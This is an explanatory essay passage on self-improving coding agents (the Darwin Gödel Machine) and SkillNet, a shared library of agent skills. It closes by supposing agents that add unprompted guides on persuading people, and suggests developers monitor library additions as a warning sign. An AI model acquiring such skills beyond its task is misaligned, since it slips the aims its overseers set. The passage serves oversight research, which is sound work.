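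In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, coding agents edit their own code. The system starts with one agent, which consists of a fixed language model and its scaffold code. In each round, the system picks an agent from a growing collection and shows a language model the record of a task that the agent failed. The language model proposes an improvement, and the agent edits its own code to implement it. The system then runs the new version on a set of coding tests and adds it to the collection if it can still edit code.

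After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, and in a separate experiment from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had acquired better tools for viewing and editing files, and had begun producing several solutions and choosing between them. These changes also helped when the researchers swapped in other language models, so they were not specific to the original one.

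Here too, the researchers set the aim by choosing the tests and the instructions to improve. The outer program decided when each agent would work on itself, so no agent had to choose between its ordinary work and getting better at it. A good part of the progress also came from selection, since many changes didn't help and the system built more often on versions that scored well. The skills stayed within programming, but programming here includes the work of self-improvement, so an agent that gets better at its tests may also get better at improving itself.

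By 2026, agents no longer had to learn every skill from their own experience. *SkillNet* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared library of more than 600,000 skills. Each skill is a folder with written instructions and sometimes programs or templates. An agent first sees only the names and short descriptions, and opens the full instructions when a description matches its task. Language models write the skills from sources such as records of earlier agents' work, software projects, office documents and users' requests. An automatic check then rates the skills on criteria including safety, completeness and whether they work.

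The researchers tested the library in simulations of household chores, online shopping and simple science experiments. Agents with the library earned 40% more reward on average and took 30% fewer steps. Their parameters did not change, so the gain came from what they could look up. In more open conditions, the agents had trouble finding the right skills and combining several of them.

People set the aim in this system too, by building the library and choosing what goes into it. Liang and colleagues describe the way AI agents had acquired skills until then as "a manual and episodic process". Their library goes far beyond any one agent's work, with sections on business, science and security, because people pooled material from many sources, not because an agent decided that it should know about a subject such as security.

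An agent with a library of guides is less likely to provide a clear case of deliberately learning a new skill. If it can open a guide to negotiation when it needs one, it has little reason to practise in advance.

Developers could still look for signs of it in what agents add to the library. Writing and testing a new skill takes effort, so most additions should relate to the work an agent has just done. If coding agents started adding guides on persuading people, without being told to and with no such task in their recent work, their developers would have good reason to ask what the guides were for.
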